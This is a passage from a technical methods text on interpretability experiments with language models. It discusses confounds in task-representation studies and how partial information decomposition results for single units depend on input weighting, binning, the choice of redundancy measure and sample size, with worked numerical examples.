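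That makes the average a good summary of content, but a risky measure of how content and task combine. In the same study, the generated text typically began with a general preamble, then repeated the prompt, recalled facts, and finally described the scene. If one task leads to a longer preamble than another, the averages will differ for that reason alone. Translating into French also adds French words to the text being averaged, so a unit that responds to French would appear to encode the task.

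### Task representations that appear just in time

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that models only partly maintain a steady representation of the task after processing an instruction or some examples. They tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion) using few-shot prompts for 14 simple tasks, such as giving an antonym, naming a capital or picking the first of five words.

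Every example had "Q:" and the query on one line, then "A:" and the answer on the next. These format tokens are identical in every task, so the researchers could compare activations on them across tasks without comparing different words. They took two measurements at each format token.

First, they trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 14 tasks a prompt contained. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time. Once the prompt contained one full example, the classifier was almost perfect at nearly every format token. Differences in vocabulary could explain some of this, since a prompt about capitals contains many country names. But accuracy also stayed high among nine tasks that used the same kinds of word lists.

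Second, they copied the activations from a format token into the matching token of a prompt with a new query and no examples, and checked whether the model then performed the task. For most tasks, this worked only at the colon just before the answer, and accuracy at the other format tokens was close to zero. A few exceptions probably arose because the answer sometimes began with the first word of the query.

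The colon's activations became more effective with more examples, but not for every task. In two counting tasks, such as counting the colours in a list of three words, they recovered less than half of the accuracy that the Gemma models reached with 32 examples in the prompt.

Some prompts combined tasks, for example by asking for the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product. In these prompts, the activations at the colon supported only the first answer. When the researchers inserted those activations at the comma before the second answer, the models got that answer right at most 0.4% of the time. Inserting activations from the matching comma in a full prompt raised accuracy to 20–46%, depending on the model.

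The evidence for a persistent signal of task identity is strong, but that signal isn't enough to make a model perform the task. The evidence that usable representations last only briefly is weaker, because Li and colleagues replaced one token in one layer at a time. A representation spread over several tokens or layers could fail this test and still guide the model.

A unit whose activation differs between tasks at an early format token may therefore reflect only which task the prompt contains. The token before the answer is a better place to look for units that help carry out the task. For a later part of a longer answer, the better place is the token before that part. The classifier also used all the activations in a layer, so its success doesn't mean any particular unit distinguishes the tasks.

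### Instructions of different lengths

Putting the instruction first makes the content's position vary with the task. If a request to translate takes four tokens and a request to judge whether the writer enjoyed the meal takes eight, the content starts at position 5 in the first task and position 9 in the second. Putting the content first keeps its position fixed, but the last token's position then varies with the length of the instruction.

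Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the match between two tokens depend only on the distance between them. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that absolute position still affects attention in these models. One source is causal attention, in which each token divides its attention among itself and all earlier tokens. If it did so evenly, the token at position 5 would give each of them 1/5, or 0.20, and the token at position 9 would give each 1/9, or 0.11. At positions 105 and 109, the shares would be 0.0095 and 0.0092, so the same four-position shift would hardly matter. The other source is activations from earlier layers, which already vary with position.

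Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the effect was largest over the first five tokens and small after about 25. Starting every prompt with the same long system message should therefore reduce the problem, although they measured attention, not the activations of single units.

There are four common ways to align the content, and each has a cost:

| Remedy | What it keeps equal | What it introduces |
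|---|---|---|
| Instructions with equal token counts | all later positions | awkward wording, and a match that may hold for only one tokenizer |
| One-word task changes | all later positions and most of the wording | a narrow range of tasks, and units that respond to the changed word |
| Padding the shorter instruction | all later positions | extra tokens that can affect the model |
| Position offsets | the position numbers of the content | a gap in the numbering, and unequal numbers of earlier tokens |

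Changing one word, such as "museum" to "café", is simplest if both words have the same number of tokens. But the changed word also appears in the facts, so a unit that responds to a repeated word may seem to combine the fact with the question.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a fixed-length slot in which each instruction comes first and padding fills the rest, so the instruction and the content always start at the same positions. But models can use padding for computation. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 sums that required a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Adding dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%, and activations on this filler contained intermediate results. Filler before the question didn't help. Padding at the start of the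 prompt is therefore safer, but the instruction then starts at different positions.

The kind of padding can also affect accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions with prompts of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace did not cause a similar drop at 2,048 tokens, and matching the lengths of two instructions takes far less padding than was used in these tests.

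Position offsets add no tokens. The software numbers the content as if the shorter instruction had been longer. Research on long prompts suggests that the resulting gap in positions may itself reduce accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid filler from the model's attention while still counting its positions, and attributed the resulting loss of accuracy to length. Liu found similar losses but added a control in which the filler stayed visible. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a number in 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points with the filler hidden but did not fall with it visible. Much of the loss in that task therefore came from the gap in positions.

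An offset of four positions may be harmless, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first content token still divides its attention among five tokens under one task and nine under the other.

Because every remedy has a drawback, it helps to vary length as well as match it. The experimenter can write a short and a long instruction for each task, matching the token counts of each version across the two tasks, and run every stimulus with all four instructions. Comparing the two versions within a task then measures the effect of length, and comparing the tasks at the same length measures the effect of task with length held constant.

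## Choosing how often each combination occurs

Once the prompts exist and the readout position is fixed, the experimenter still has to decide how much each combination of stimulus and task should count. The *response table*, p(y|s,c), gives the distribution of a unit's activation in each cell. The *input distribution*, p(s,c), gives each cell's share of the data. Information measures use the product of the two:

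p(y,s,c) = p(s,c) × p(y|s,c)

*Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (Perrone and Ay, 2015) describes a system with several inputs as a *channel*, a table that assigns a distribution of outputs to each combination of inputs. The channel is separate from the input distribution, which specifies how often each combination occurs, so the same channel can be paired with any input distribution. Partial information decomposition (PID) uses the product of the two, so its results depend on both.

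In the museum and café example, when all eight cells are equally common, the unit that carries the correct answer has half a bit of information unique to the stimulus and half a bit of synergy. If the experimenter keeps only the days when both places are open or both are closed, the stimulus alone determines the answer. If the experimenter instead keeps only the opposite-answer items, where one place is open and the other closed, neither the stimulus nor the task alone helps predict the answer.

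| Stimuli in the data | I(Y;S) | I(Y;C) | I(Y;S,C) | Unq_S | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only those where the facts agree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| all four, equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only those where the facts differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mixtures of same-answer and opposite-answer items give intermediate values. Let q be the share of opposite-answer items, with the two stimuli of each kind equally common and both tasks equally common for every stimulus. Knowing the stimulus leaves one bit of uncertainty about Y in a share q of the prompts and none in the rest, so I(Y;S) = 1 − q and Syn = q. Two laboratories studying the same unit could therefore report 0.1 bit and 0.9 bit of synergy if one used 10% opposite-answer items and the other used 90%.

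Some units are less sensitive to how often each combination occurs. The exclusive-or unit, which depends on the question and the museum's status but ignores the café's, has one bit of synergy in all three sets. On opposite-answer items, it has the same activations as the unit that carries the correct answer, so the two units can't be distinguished using only those items.

### Three cases worked by hand

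In the museum and café examples, the task had no information of its own, so the PID equations fixed the whole split. Other cases need a definition of redundancy. The simplest is *minimum mutual information* (MMI), which takes the smaller of the two single-source values:

Red = min( I(Y;S), I(Y;C) )

Other definitions can give different values. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that MMI gives the largest redundancy and synergy of any PID with non-negative parts.

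In the next three cases, S and C are each 0 or 1. Let h(p) be the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. The cases use h(0.5) = 1, h(0.1) = h(0.9) = 0.469, h(0.25) = 0.811 and h(0.45) = 0.993.

Suppose a unit copies S, so Y always equals S, and S and C agree in 90% of prompts. The two cells where S and C agree each have a share of 0.45, and the other two have 0.05 each. Knowing S is enough to determine Y, while guessing Y from C is wrong 10% of the time.

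I(Y;S) = 1

I(Y;C) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531

I(Y;S,C) = 1

Red = min(1, 0.531) = 0.531

Unq_S = 1 − 0.531 = 0.469

Unq_C = 0.531 − 0.531 = 0

Syn = 1 − 0.531 − 0.469 − 0 = 0

This unit does not use the task at all, yet more than half of its information counts as available from the task. The result doesn't depend on the choice of MMI, because C adds no information once S is known, and Van Santen and colleagues prove that all non-negative decompositions agree in that case.

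If a unit computes Y = S AND C and all four combinations of S and C are equally common, Y is 1 in a quarter of prompts. When S is 0, Y must be 0, but when S is 1, Y equals C, so one full bit of uncertainty remains. The same holds with S and C exchanged.

I(Y;S) = h(0.25) − (½ × 0 + ½ × 1) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311

I(Y;C) = 0.311

I(Y;S,C) = 0.811

Red = 0.311

Unq_S = Unq_C = 0

Syn = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5

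When C is 1 in 90% of prompts, and S is still 1 in half of them and independent of C, the same AND unit gives Y = 1 in 45% of prompts.

I(Y;S) = h(0.45) − ½ × h(0.9) = 0.993 − 0.234 = 0.758

I(Y;C) = h(0.45) − 0.9 × h(0.5) = 0.993 − 0.9 = 0.093

I(Y;S,C) = 0.993

Red = 0.093

Unq_S = 0.758 − 0.093 = 0.666, before rounding the two terms

Unq_C = 0

Syn = 0.993 − 0.093 − 0.666 = 0.234

Making C equal to 1 in only 10% of prompts reverses the picture:

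| AND unit, S balanced | Red | Unq_S | Unq_C | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 in 10% of prompts | 0.052 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| C = 1 in 50% of prompts | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| C = 1 in 90% of prompts | 0.093 | 0.666 | 0 | 0.234 |

A reader who saw only the top row might call the AND unit a task unit, and one who saw only the bottom row might call it a stimulus unit. When C is nearly always 1, the unit nearly always matches S. When C is rarely 1, most of the uncertainty about Y comes from not knowing whether the rare task has come up.

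In *Contrasting information theoretic decompositions of modulatory and arithmetic interactions*, Kay and Phillips (2018) found similar shifts in simulated neurons with a driving input and a context input. They tested eight rules for combining the inputs, each at input correlations of 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.8, the four clusters of inputs have shares of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, like the cells of the copying unit above. At 0.2, the shares are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Lowering the correlation greatly reduced the shared information and raised the unique information for every rule except multiplication and division, which transmit mostly synergy. For the copying unit, the same change would cut redundancy from 0.531 to 0.029 bit and raise the information unique to S from 0.469 to 0.971 bit.

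### Redundancy from the prompts and redundancy from the unit

The copying unit has redundancy because S and C are correlated in the prompts. The AND unit has redundancy even when S and C are independent, because of the function it computes. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, call the first kind *source redundancy* and the second *mechanistic redundancy*.

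Two dice, numbered 0 to 5, illustrate the difference between redundancy that comes from the rule for combining inputs and redundancy that comes from correlation between the inputs. The output is α × (first die) + (second die), which is the ordinary total when α = 1 and identifies both rolls when α = 6. When the dice are independent, the paper's measure gives the most redundancy for the ordinary total and none for α = 6. As the dice become more correlated, the correlation accounts for more of the redundancy. When the dice always match, redundancy is about 2.58 bits for every value of α.

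Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic redundancy should count as redundancy. The argument against it is that when task and stimulus are independent, learning one reveals nothing about the other, so it is hard to see what information they could share. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables*, mention several studies that treat positive redundancy between uncorrelated sources as a flaw in a measure.

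Harder and colleagues reply that redundancy concerns the output, not the inputs. The AND unit's output, Y, must be 0 if either S or C is 0. Observing a 0 in either input therefore supports the same conclusion about Y, even though neither input helps to predict the other. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, accepts this and designs a measure for mechanistic redundancy.

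*Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield, 2018) describes the criticism that one popular measure artificially correlates the sources and so overestimates redundancy. For the balanced AND unit, that measure and MMI both give a redundancy of 0.311 bit, while the paper's own measure gives 0.082 bit.

Liardi and colleagues connect the dispute to the more basic choice of using a measure that stays the same when someone renames the outcomes one for one, as all 19 measures they compare do. They argue that such a measure can't isolate what comes from the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities up to renaming. On this view, "mechanistic" describes a situation in which redundancy appears without correlated inputs, not a component that a PID can extract.

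For the balanced AND unit, Van Santen and colleagues consider both 0 and 0.311 bit defensible, because the three information values don't show whether S and C provide the same content. That seems right, and it means that the experimenter has to state which convention the analysis uses. The choice also sets the synergy. Rewriting the formula for synergy minus redundancy in terms of the link between S and C gives

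Syn = Red + I(S;C|Y) − I(S;C)

In a balanced crossed set, S and C are independent, so I(S;C) = 0 and synergy is at least as large as redundancy. Any increase in mechanistic redundancy under a given measure raises synergy by the same amount. For the AND unit, synergy exceeds redundancy by I(S;C|Y) = 0.189 bit, whichever measure is used.

Pica and colleagues found a related pattern without assuming that the sources are independent. They compared the PIDs obtained by treating each of three variables in turn as the target, and used this comparison to split redundancy into a source part and a non-source part. Synergy was positive whenever the non-source part was positive.

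Crossing stimulus and task with equal weights removes source redundancy but not mechanistic redundancy, which can vary even for the same unit. S and C are independent in all three rows of the AND table, so all the redundancy in those rows is mechanistic, yet it ranges from 0.052 to 0.311 bits.

Perrone and Ay avoid the issue by combining redundant and unique information into one term for what single inputs contribute, and keeping synergy separate. If an output copies one of three identical inputs, they count one bit from single inputs and no synergy, because the correlation between the inputs does not affect the channel. Their measure of synergy still depends on how often each input occurs, because it is the distance from the unit's channel to the nearest channel without synergy, averaged over inputs weighted by their frequency.

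### What reweighting cannot change

One result does carry over from one set of frequencies to another. It uses *conditional mutual information*, I(Y;C|S), which measures how much the task reduces uncertainty about the activation once the stimulus is known. By definition, this is the information from both sources minus the information from the stimulus alone. Substituting the PID equations gives

I(Y;C|S) = I(Y;S,C) − I(Y;S)

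= (Red + Unq_S + Unq_C + Syn) − (Red + Unq_S)

= Unq_C + Syn

James and colleagues describe this as conditioning that removes redundancy and adds synergy. The identity holds for every two-source PID, including those with negative parts, because it follows from the equations alone.

Whether I(Y;C|S) is zero depends only on the response table, provided that every cell occurs. To see why, write it as a weighted sum over cells:

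I(Y;C|S) = Σ p(s,c) × D( p(y|s,c) ‖ p(y|s) )

Here p(y|s) is the distribution of activations for stimulus s with all its tasks mixed together. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the sum is zero. Every weight p(s,c) is positive, so every D must be zero, and the activation has the same distribution under every task for any given stimulus. Conversely, suppose the response table has this property. Then p(y|s) is an average of identical distributions, so it equals p(y|s,c) in every cell, and the sum is zero whatever the weights are. Whether the sum is zero therefore depends only on the response table, which completes the proof.

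Every cell must occur. With only the agreeing museum and café items, I(Y;C|S) is zero for the unit that carries the correct answer, even though the task strongly affects this unit on the missing opposite-answer items. If those items make up 1% of the prompts, the value rises to only 0.01 bit.

The size of I(Y;C|S) depends on how often each combination occurs. For the AND unit with independent inputs, it equals the share of prompts with S = 1 times the entropy of C. With S balanced, that is 0.5 bit when C is 1 in 50% of prompts, 0.234 bit when C is 1 in 90%, and 0.040 bit when C is 1 in 99%. The split between unique and synergistic information also changes. All of it is synergy when C is 1 in 50% or 90% of prompts. When C is 1 in 10%, I(Y;C|S) is again 0.234 bit, but 0.134 bit is unique to C and 0.100 bit is synergy.

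By the same argument, I(Y;S|C) = Unq_S + Syn, which is zero only if the stimulus makes no difference under any task. If all cells occur and either I(Y;S|C) or I(Y;C|S) is zero, the unit doesn't depend on one of the two variables, so it isn't conjunctive under any weighting.

A unit can have positive values for both I(Y;S|C) and I(Y;C|S) without being conjunctive. A unit whose activation is S + C is purely additive, but when all four cells are equally common, both values are 1 bit. Under MMI, it has 0.5 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, twice as much synergy as the AND unit.

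This happens because MMI synergy always equals the conditional information of the weaker source, as Van Santen and colleagues point out. When every cell occurs, MMI therefore assigns some synergy to every unit that depends on both variables, however it combines them. They also simulated binary outputs from an additive logistic model, in which the two inputs contribute separately to the log-odds of the output. MMI attributed more than 1% of the total information to synergy in 86% of the simulations. Another non-negative PID could set an average of 68% of the MMI synergy to zero.

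The direct test for conjunctive encoding is the interaction between stimulus and task, calculated from the average activation in each cell. This calculation doesn't use the cells' frequencies, so overweighting a cell can't create or remove an interaction. A PID can describe how much the dependence matters in a given set of prompts, but only after we have identified the kind of dependence from the response table.

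### Equal weights, natural frequencies and natural marginals

Suppose an experimenter has a log of requests to a language model. The stimulus is either code or prose, and the task is either to debug it or to summarise it. In the log, 40% of requests are to debug code, 10% are to summarise code, 50% are to summarise prose and none are to debug prose.

The four cells can be weighted in three obvious ways. *Equal weighting* gives each cell a share of 0.25. *Natural frequencies* give each cell its share in the log. A *product of natural marginals* keeps how common each text type and each task is in the log, but makes text type and task independent. Half the texts are code and 40% of the tasks are debugging, so this third weighting gives code to debug a share of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

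| Cell | Equal weighting | Natural frequencies | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| code, debug | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| code, summarise | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| prose, debug | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| prose, summarise | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Now consider a unit that is active only when the text is code and the task is to debug it. This is the AND unit again, and MMI gives three different descriptions of it:

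| Weighting | Red | Unq_S | Unq_C | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Natural frequencies | 0.610 | 0 | 0.361 | 0 |
| Product of marginals | 0.236 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.400 |

Every debugging request in the log comes with code, so when prompts are sampled at their natural frequencies, a unit that responds only to code and debugging together has the same activations as one that responds to debugging and ignores the text. The two units differ only on requests to debug prose, and the log has none. A different redundancy measure wouldn't help, because the data for the two units are identical.

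Each weighting suits a different purpose:

| Weighting | What it can establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | how the unit uses the two variables across the chosen combinations | rare or odd combinations count as much as common ones |
| Natural frequencies | how much of each kind of information the unit carries in ordinary use | correlated variables and empty cells |
| Product of marginals | how much it would carry if content and task kept their usual popularity but were no longer tied together | weight on combinations that may never occur |

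If nobody has run a prompt for a combination of stimulus and task context, that cell of the response table is undefined, and changing the weights can't fill it. Perrone and Ay note that conditional probabilities define a channel when every input has positive probability. Several discrete PID measures also require every combination to occur, according to Liardi and colleagues. An experimenter studying a language model can fill an empty cell by writing the missing prompt and running it.

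Running the prompt may not settle the matter, though, because every combination should make sense, and a request to debug a paragraph about soup doesn't. Equal weighting would still give this combination a quarter of the total weight, and multiplying the marginals would give it a fifth.

Replacing "debug" with "find the mistake" would solve the problem here. If no natural wording exists, the experimenter can leave the cell out and limit the conclusion to how the unit responds to code under the two tasks. This claim is narrower than one about stimulus and task in general, but the data can support it.

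A less obvious problem with equal weighting is that it depends on how the experimenter divides up the levels. Suppose the experimenter splits "debug" into two tasks, "find the bug" and "fix the bug", and the unit responds to both in the same way. Debugging now has two-thirds of the weight instead of half. Under MMI, the unit's redundancy falls from 0.311 to 0.252 bit, its synergy falls from 0.5 to 0.459 bit, and 0.208 bit becomes unique to the stimulus, even though the unit and the range of texts are unchanged.

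The weights in the analysis don't have to match the number of prompts run for each combination. If a combination makes up 0.1% of ordinary use, a log of 10,000 requests contains about ten examples, which is too few to estimate a distribution of activations. The experimenter can instead run 200 prompts in every cell, estimate each entry of the response table equally well, and then give the rare cell a weight of 0.001. The same measurements can then be used for all three weightings.

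### How the number of levels limits the result

The number of stimuli and tasks puts a ceiling on the information, whatever the unit does. A variable with m levels has an entropy of at most log₂ m bits, so

Unq_C + Syn = I(Y;C|S) ≤ log₂(number of tasks)

Unq_S + Syn = I(Y;S|C) ≤ log₂(number of stimuli)

If no part is negative, synergy can't exceed the smaller of these limits. With two tasks, it can't exceed 1 bit. If one of them makes up 90% of the prompts for every stimulus, the limit falls to h(0.1), or 0.469 bits.

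This makes it risky to compare synergy as a share of the total. With two tasks and 1,000 equally common stimuli, a unit with finely graded activations could carry almost 10 bits about the stimulus but at most 1 bit of synergy. A low share might therefore reflect the small number of tasks. The same unit could have a much higher share in a study with 4 stimuli and 4 tasks.

Adding levels can also change the synergy of a unit that follows one simple rule. The museum and café example could include more places, each open in half the prompts independently of the others and each asked about equally often. The unit would still be active whenever the correct answer is "open".

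| Number of places | Cells | Unq_S | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.219 | 0.781 |

With more places, they are less likely to all have the same status, so the stimulus alone determines the answer less often. Three places all agree in a quarter of the prompts. In the other three-quarters, one place differs from the other two, and the remaining uncertainty about the answer is h(1/3), or 0.918 bit. The synergy is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bit. It approaches 1 bit as the number of places grows, so finding more synergy with four places than with two does not show that the unit has become more conjunctive.

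### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the response table, with the number of prompts in each cell. Readers can multiply the table by a different p(s,c) and calculate a new decomposition without running the model again. They can't do this from a synergy value alone, because many combinations of response table and weights produce the same value.

Each entry p(y|s,c) in the response table is an average over wordings, orders and other nuisance factors, weighted by how often each occurs in that cell. If this mix differs between cells, reweighting the cells can't correct for it, so the experimenter should report the mix.

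The experimenter should report the decomposition under at least two weightings. If a suitable log exists, equal weighting and natural frequencies make a good pair, because equal weighting separates the two variables while natural frequencies keep the correlation found in ordinary use. If some combinations never occur in the log, the experimenter should identify them and, provided that the missing prompts make sense, add a third weighting that uses the product of the marginals. Without a log, the experimenter can pair equal weighting with a second set of weights that gives opposite-answer items a different share.

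It also helps to report I(Y;C|S) and I(Y;S|C) under each weighting, since their values don't depend on how redundancy is defined. If a unit has an interaction in its response table, and its synergy is high under equal weighting but almost zero under natural frequencies, the experimenter can say that the unit combines stimulus and task, but that this seldom shows in the prompts people usually write.

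## Estimating the three kinds of information from activations

The museum and café units had activations of exactly 0 or 1, so many prompts shared a value. A real unit's activation has many decimal places, and two different prompts rarely produce the same one. Suppose an experimenter crosses 8 stimuli with 2 tasks, weights the 16 cells equally and runs one prompt in each, so that nothing but S and C varies. If all 16 activations differ, even in the sixth decimal place, each one identifies its cell:

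I(Y;S) = 3 bits

I(Y;C) = 1 bit

I(Y;S,C) = 4 bits

Minimum mutual information (MMI) then gives 1 bit of redundancy, 2 bits unique to the stimulus and 1 bit of synergy. A measure that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014 gives 3 bits unique to the stimulus, 1 bit unique to the task and no synergy. Each measure would give the same result for any 16 distinct numbers, so neither result describes the unit.

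### Supplying the missing uncertainty

The calculation is informative only if activations from different cells can be confused with each other. The most natural way to make this possible is to add nuisance variation by running each cell with many wordings, so that the activations within a cell spread out and overlap with those from other cells. The information then measures how well the activation identifies the cell when the wording is unknown. Its size depends on how varied the wordings are, because near-identical paraphrases leave the cells almost separate.

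Adding random noise to the activations has a similar effect. If the activations for two equally common cells differ by two standard deviations of the noise, the noisy activation carries 0.49 bit about which cell it came from. If they differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, it carries 0.007 bit. The noise level therefore determines how large a difference must be to add noticeably to the measured information.

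Binning replaces each activation with the interval it falls in. Experimenters usually need it, or some other kind of smoothing, even with varied wordings, because a finite set of real numbers still contains hardly any repeats. Take a unit with an activation of 0 when S and C are both 0, 0.1 when only C is 1, 0.2 when only S is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The table divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, with all four cells equally common:

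| Bins | I(Y;S,C) | Red, MMI | Syn, MMI | Red, Bertschinger | Syn, Bertschinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two bins, this is the AND unit. With 16 bins, the synergy doubles under one measure and falls to zero under the other, although the activations are the same. An experimenter who tried several bin widths and reported only one could get very different results depending on the choice, so it is best to fix the bins in advance and also report results for coarser and finer bins.

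Binning can also make an uncertain model look confident. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* that when a model gives A, B, C and D equal probabilities, software that picks the most probable letter may choose A every time. A set of such prompts would then look like a confident preference for A, so they average the probabilities instead.

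Some estimators avoid bins. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) defines a redundancy measure by letting the bins become ever finer, and estimates it from the distances between neighbouring data points. The user must still choose the relative scale of the two sources, for example whether one is in centimetres or feet, because it affects the result. Stimulus and task are usually labels with no natural distance between them, so the method doesn't transfer directly.

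### Two more measures, and the AND unit

MMI compares amounts of information without measuring whether the two sources provide the same content. James and colleagues also point out that at least one of the two unique parts is always zero under MMI, so a study that uses it can never find a unit with both information unique to the stimulus and information unique to the task.

The Bertschinger measure starts from unique information. It considers every joint distribution Q of S, C and Y in which S and Y are related exactly as in the data, and so are C and Y. The relation between S and C is free to change. Then

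Unq_S = min over Q of I_Q(Y;S|C)

and the PID identities give the other parts. The minimum is the least that S could add to C, given only what each source reveals about Y by itself.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, replace the search with a single distribution, in which S and C are independent once Y is known:

q(s,c|y) = p(s|y) × p(c|y)

Their unique information is I_Q(Y;S|C) under this Q, and their redundancy equals the mutual information between S and C under it.

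The balanced AND unit shows how the two measures differ. When Y is 1, S and C are both 1. When Y is 0, only S is 1 in a third of the prompts, and only C is 1 in another third. The Bertschinger measure allows these two thirds to coincide. S and C are then always equal, so S adds no information about Y beyond what C provides, and the unique information is zero. Under the rule of Lyu and colleagues, S and C are both 1 in a ninth of the prompts where Y is 0, so each source still adds some information.

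| Measure | Red | Unq_S | Unq_C | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Bertschinger | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.270 |

The argument for the Bertschinger values comes from decision theory. Someone who sees only S faces the same odds about Y as someone who sees only C, so neither has an advantage in any bet on Y. Liardi and colleagues report the objection that this betting set-up may be too narrow. Critics also fault this measure for artificially correlating the sources, which matters in a crossed design because the experimenter has deliberately made S and C independent. The distribution that Lyu and colleagues use also correlates them, though less, and that correlation equals the 0.082 bit of redundancy. Researchers can't tell from the data which comparison is right. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no measure is always preferable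 and that the choice has to depend on the problem and the type of data.

### Properties that cannot all hold

A better definition won't remove every difficulty, because some reasonable requirements contradict each other. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved this for three of them, even with only two sources:

- No part is negative.
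- Renaming the outcomes one for one doesn't change the result.
- The redundancy about a pair of targets equals the redundancy about the first, plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

The third requirement is a *chain rule*, which ordinary mutual information obeys. The proof uses an example that can be applied to two units in a model. S and C are independent and balanced, unit 1 copies S, and unit 2 is active when S and C differ.

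Taking unit 1 first gives a total redundancy of 0. C gives no information about unit 1, so the sources share no information about it, and once unit 1 is known, S is known too and can't add anything about unit 2. Taking unit 2 first gives a total of 1 bit for the same pair of units. Neither S nor C alone gives any information about unit 2, but once unit 2 is known, S and C determine each other, so either of them completely determines unit 1.

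Any two of the three requirements can hold together. MMI and the Bertschinger measure satisfy the first two for two sources, so they must violate the chain rule. The discrete version of the measure that Ehrlich and colleagues use keeps the chain rule but allows negative parts. As a result, an experimenter can't generally build up a layer's redundancy unit by unit.

Merging bins can increase the measured redundancy, even though it discards detail about the activation. In the binning table, redundancy under the Bertschinger measure rises from 0 to 0.311 bit as the bins get coarser. James and colleagues explain that a measure cannot rule out such increases if, like the Bertschinger measure, it allows redundancy between independent sources but assigns none when the target simply records two independent sources.

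The problem is worse with three sources, which matters to an experimenter who wants to add wording as a third source beside stimulus and task. Suppose the third source is 1 when S and C differ and 0 when they match, and the target records all three. Each source provides 1 bit, but the target contains only 2 bits, so the sources must share some information. Yet any two of the sources are independent and together determine the whole target. If independent sources share no information about a target that just records them, then no two of these sources can share any, which contradicts the bit count. Matthias and colleagues show that the contradiction persists for any larger number of sources.

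Under similar requirements, Lyu and colleagues construct two three-source systems whose parts are all identical, although one has 3 bits of total information and the other has 2. No rule for adding up the parts could recover both totals, so it is safer to keep two sources and treat wording as nuisance variation.

### How a small sample creates synergy

Even with the measure and the bins fixed, a unit that ignores both variables will appear to carry information, because chance alone makes some bins fuller in some cells. The effect has a simple approximation. An entropy calculated from N prompts and R possible bins is too low by about

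(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The estimate of H(Y) uses all N prompts. The estimate of H(Y|S,C) uses only N/K prompts in each of K equally common cells, so it is too low by K times as much. The information is the difference between the two, and it comes out too high by

(K − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 16 cells, 8 bins and 640 prompts, or 40 per cell, a unit that responds to nothing gets these average values:

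| Term | Groups | Apparent information |
|---|---|---|
| I(Y;S,C) | 16 | 0.118 bit |
| I(Y;S) | 8 | 0.055 bit |
| I(Y;C) | 2 | 0.008 bit |

Synergy minus redundancy is the first value minus the other two, which is 0.055 bit. Sampling error therefore doesn't cancel in the subtraction, and it biases the result towards synergy because the joint term splits the data most finely.

Ten times as many prompts would reduce the excess to 0.006 bit, but they have to be new prompts, because running the same prompt again yields the same activation. Ten close paraphrases of one prompt also add much less than ten unrelated prompts. Using more bins increases the bias. With 32 bins, the formula gives an excess of 0.24 bit, although the approximation is poor when a cell has barely more prompts than bins.

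Three corrections are common. The first subtracts the formula's value from each of the three information terms before calculating the decomposition. The second relies on the bias being proportional to 1/N. If I(N) is the estimate from all the prompts and I(N/2) is the average estimate from random halves, then 2 × I(N) − I(N/2) cancels the bias. For the empty unit above, this gives 2 × 0.118 − 0.237, or about 0.

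The third correction uses shuffling. The experimenter randomly reassigns the activations to prompts many times, which destroys every real dependence between them but keeps the numbers of prompts and bins the same, then subtracts the average information across the shuffles from the original estimate. Riedl and Rosas mention that researchers often use permuted data to correct a related score for emergence.

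Shuffling can overcorrect for bias. If all of a unit's activations within each cell fall in one bin, a balanced sample estimates the unit's information exactly. Shuffling scatters the activations across bins in every cell, which introduces a bias that the real data lack.

The shuffle also has to match the question:

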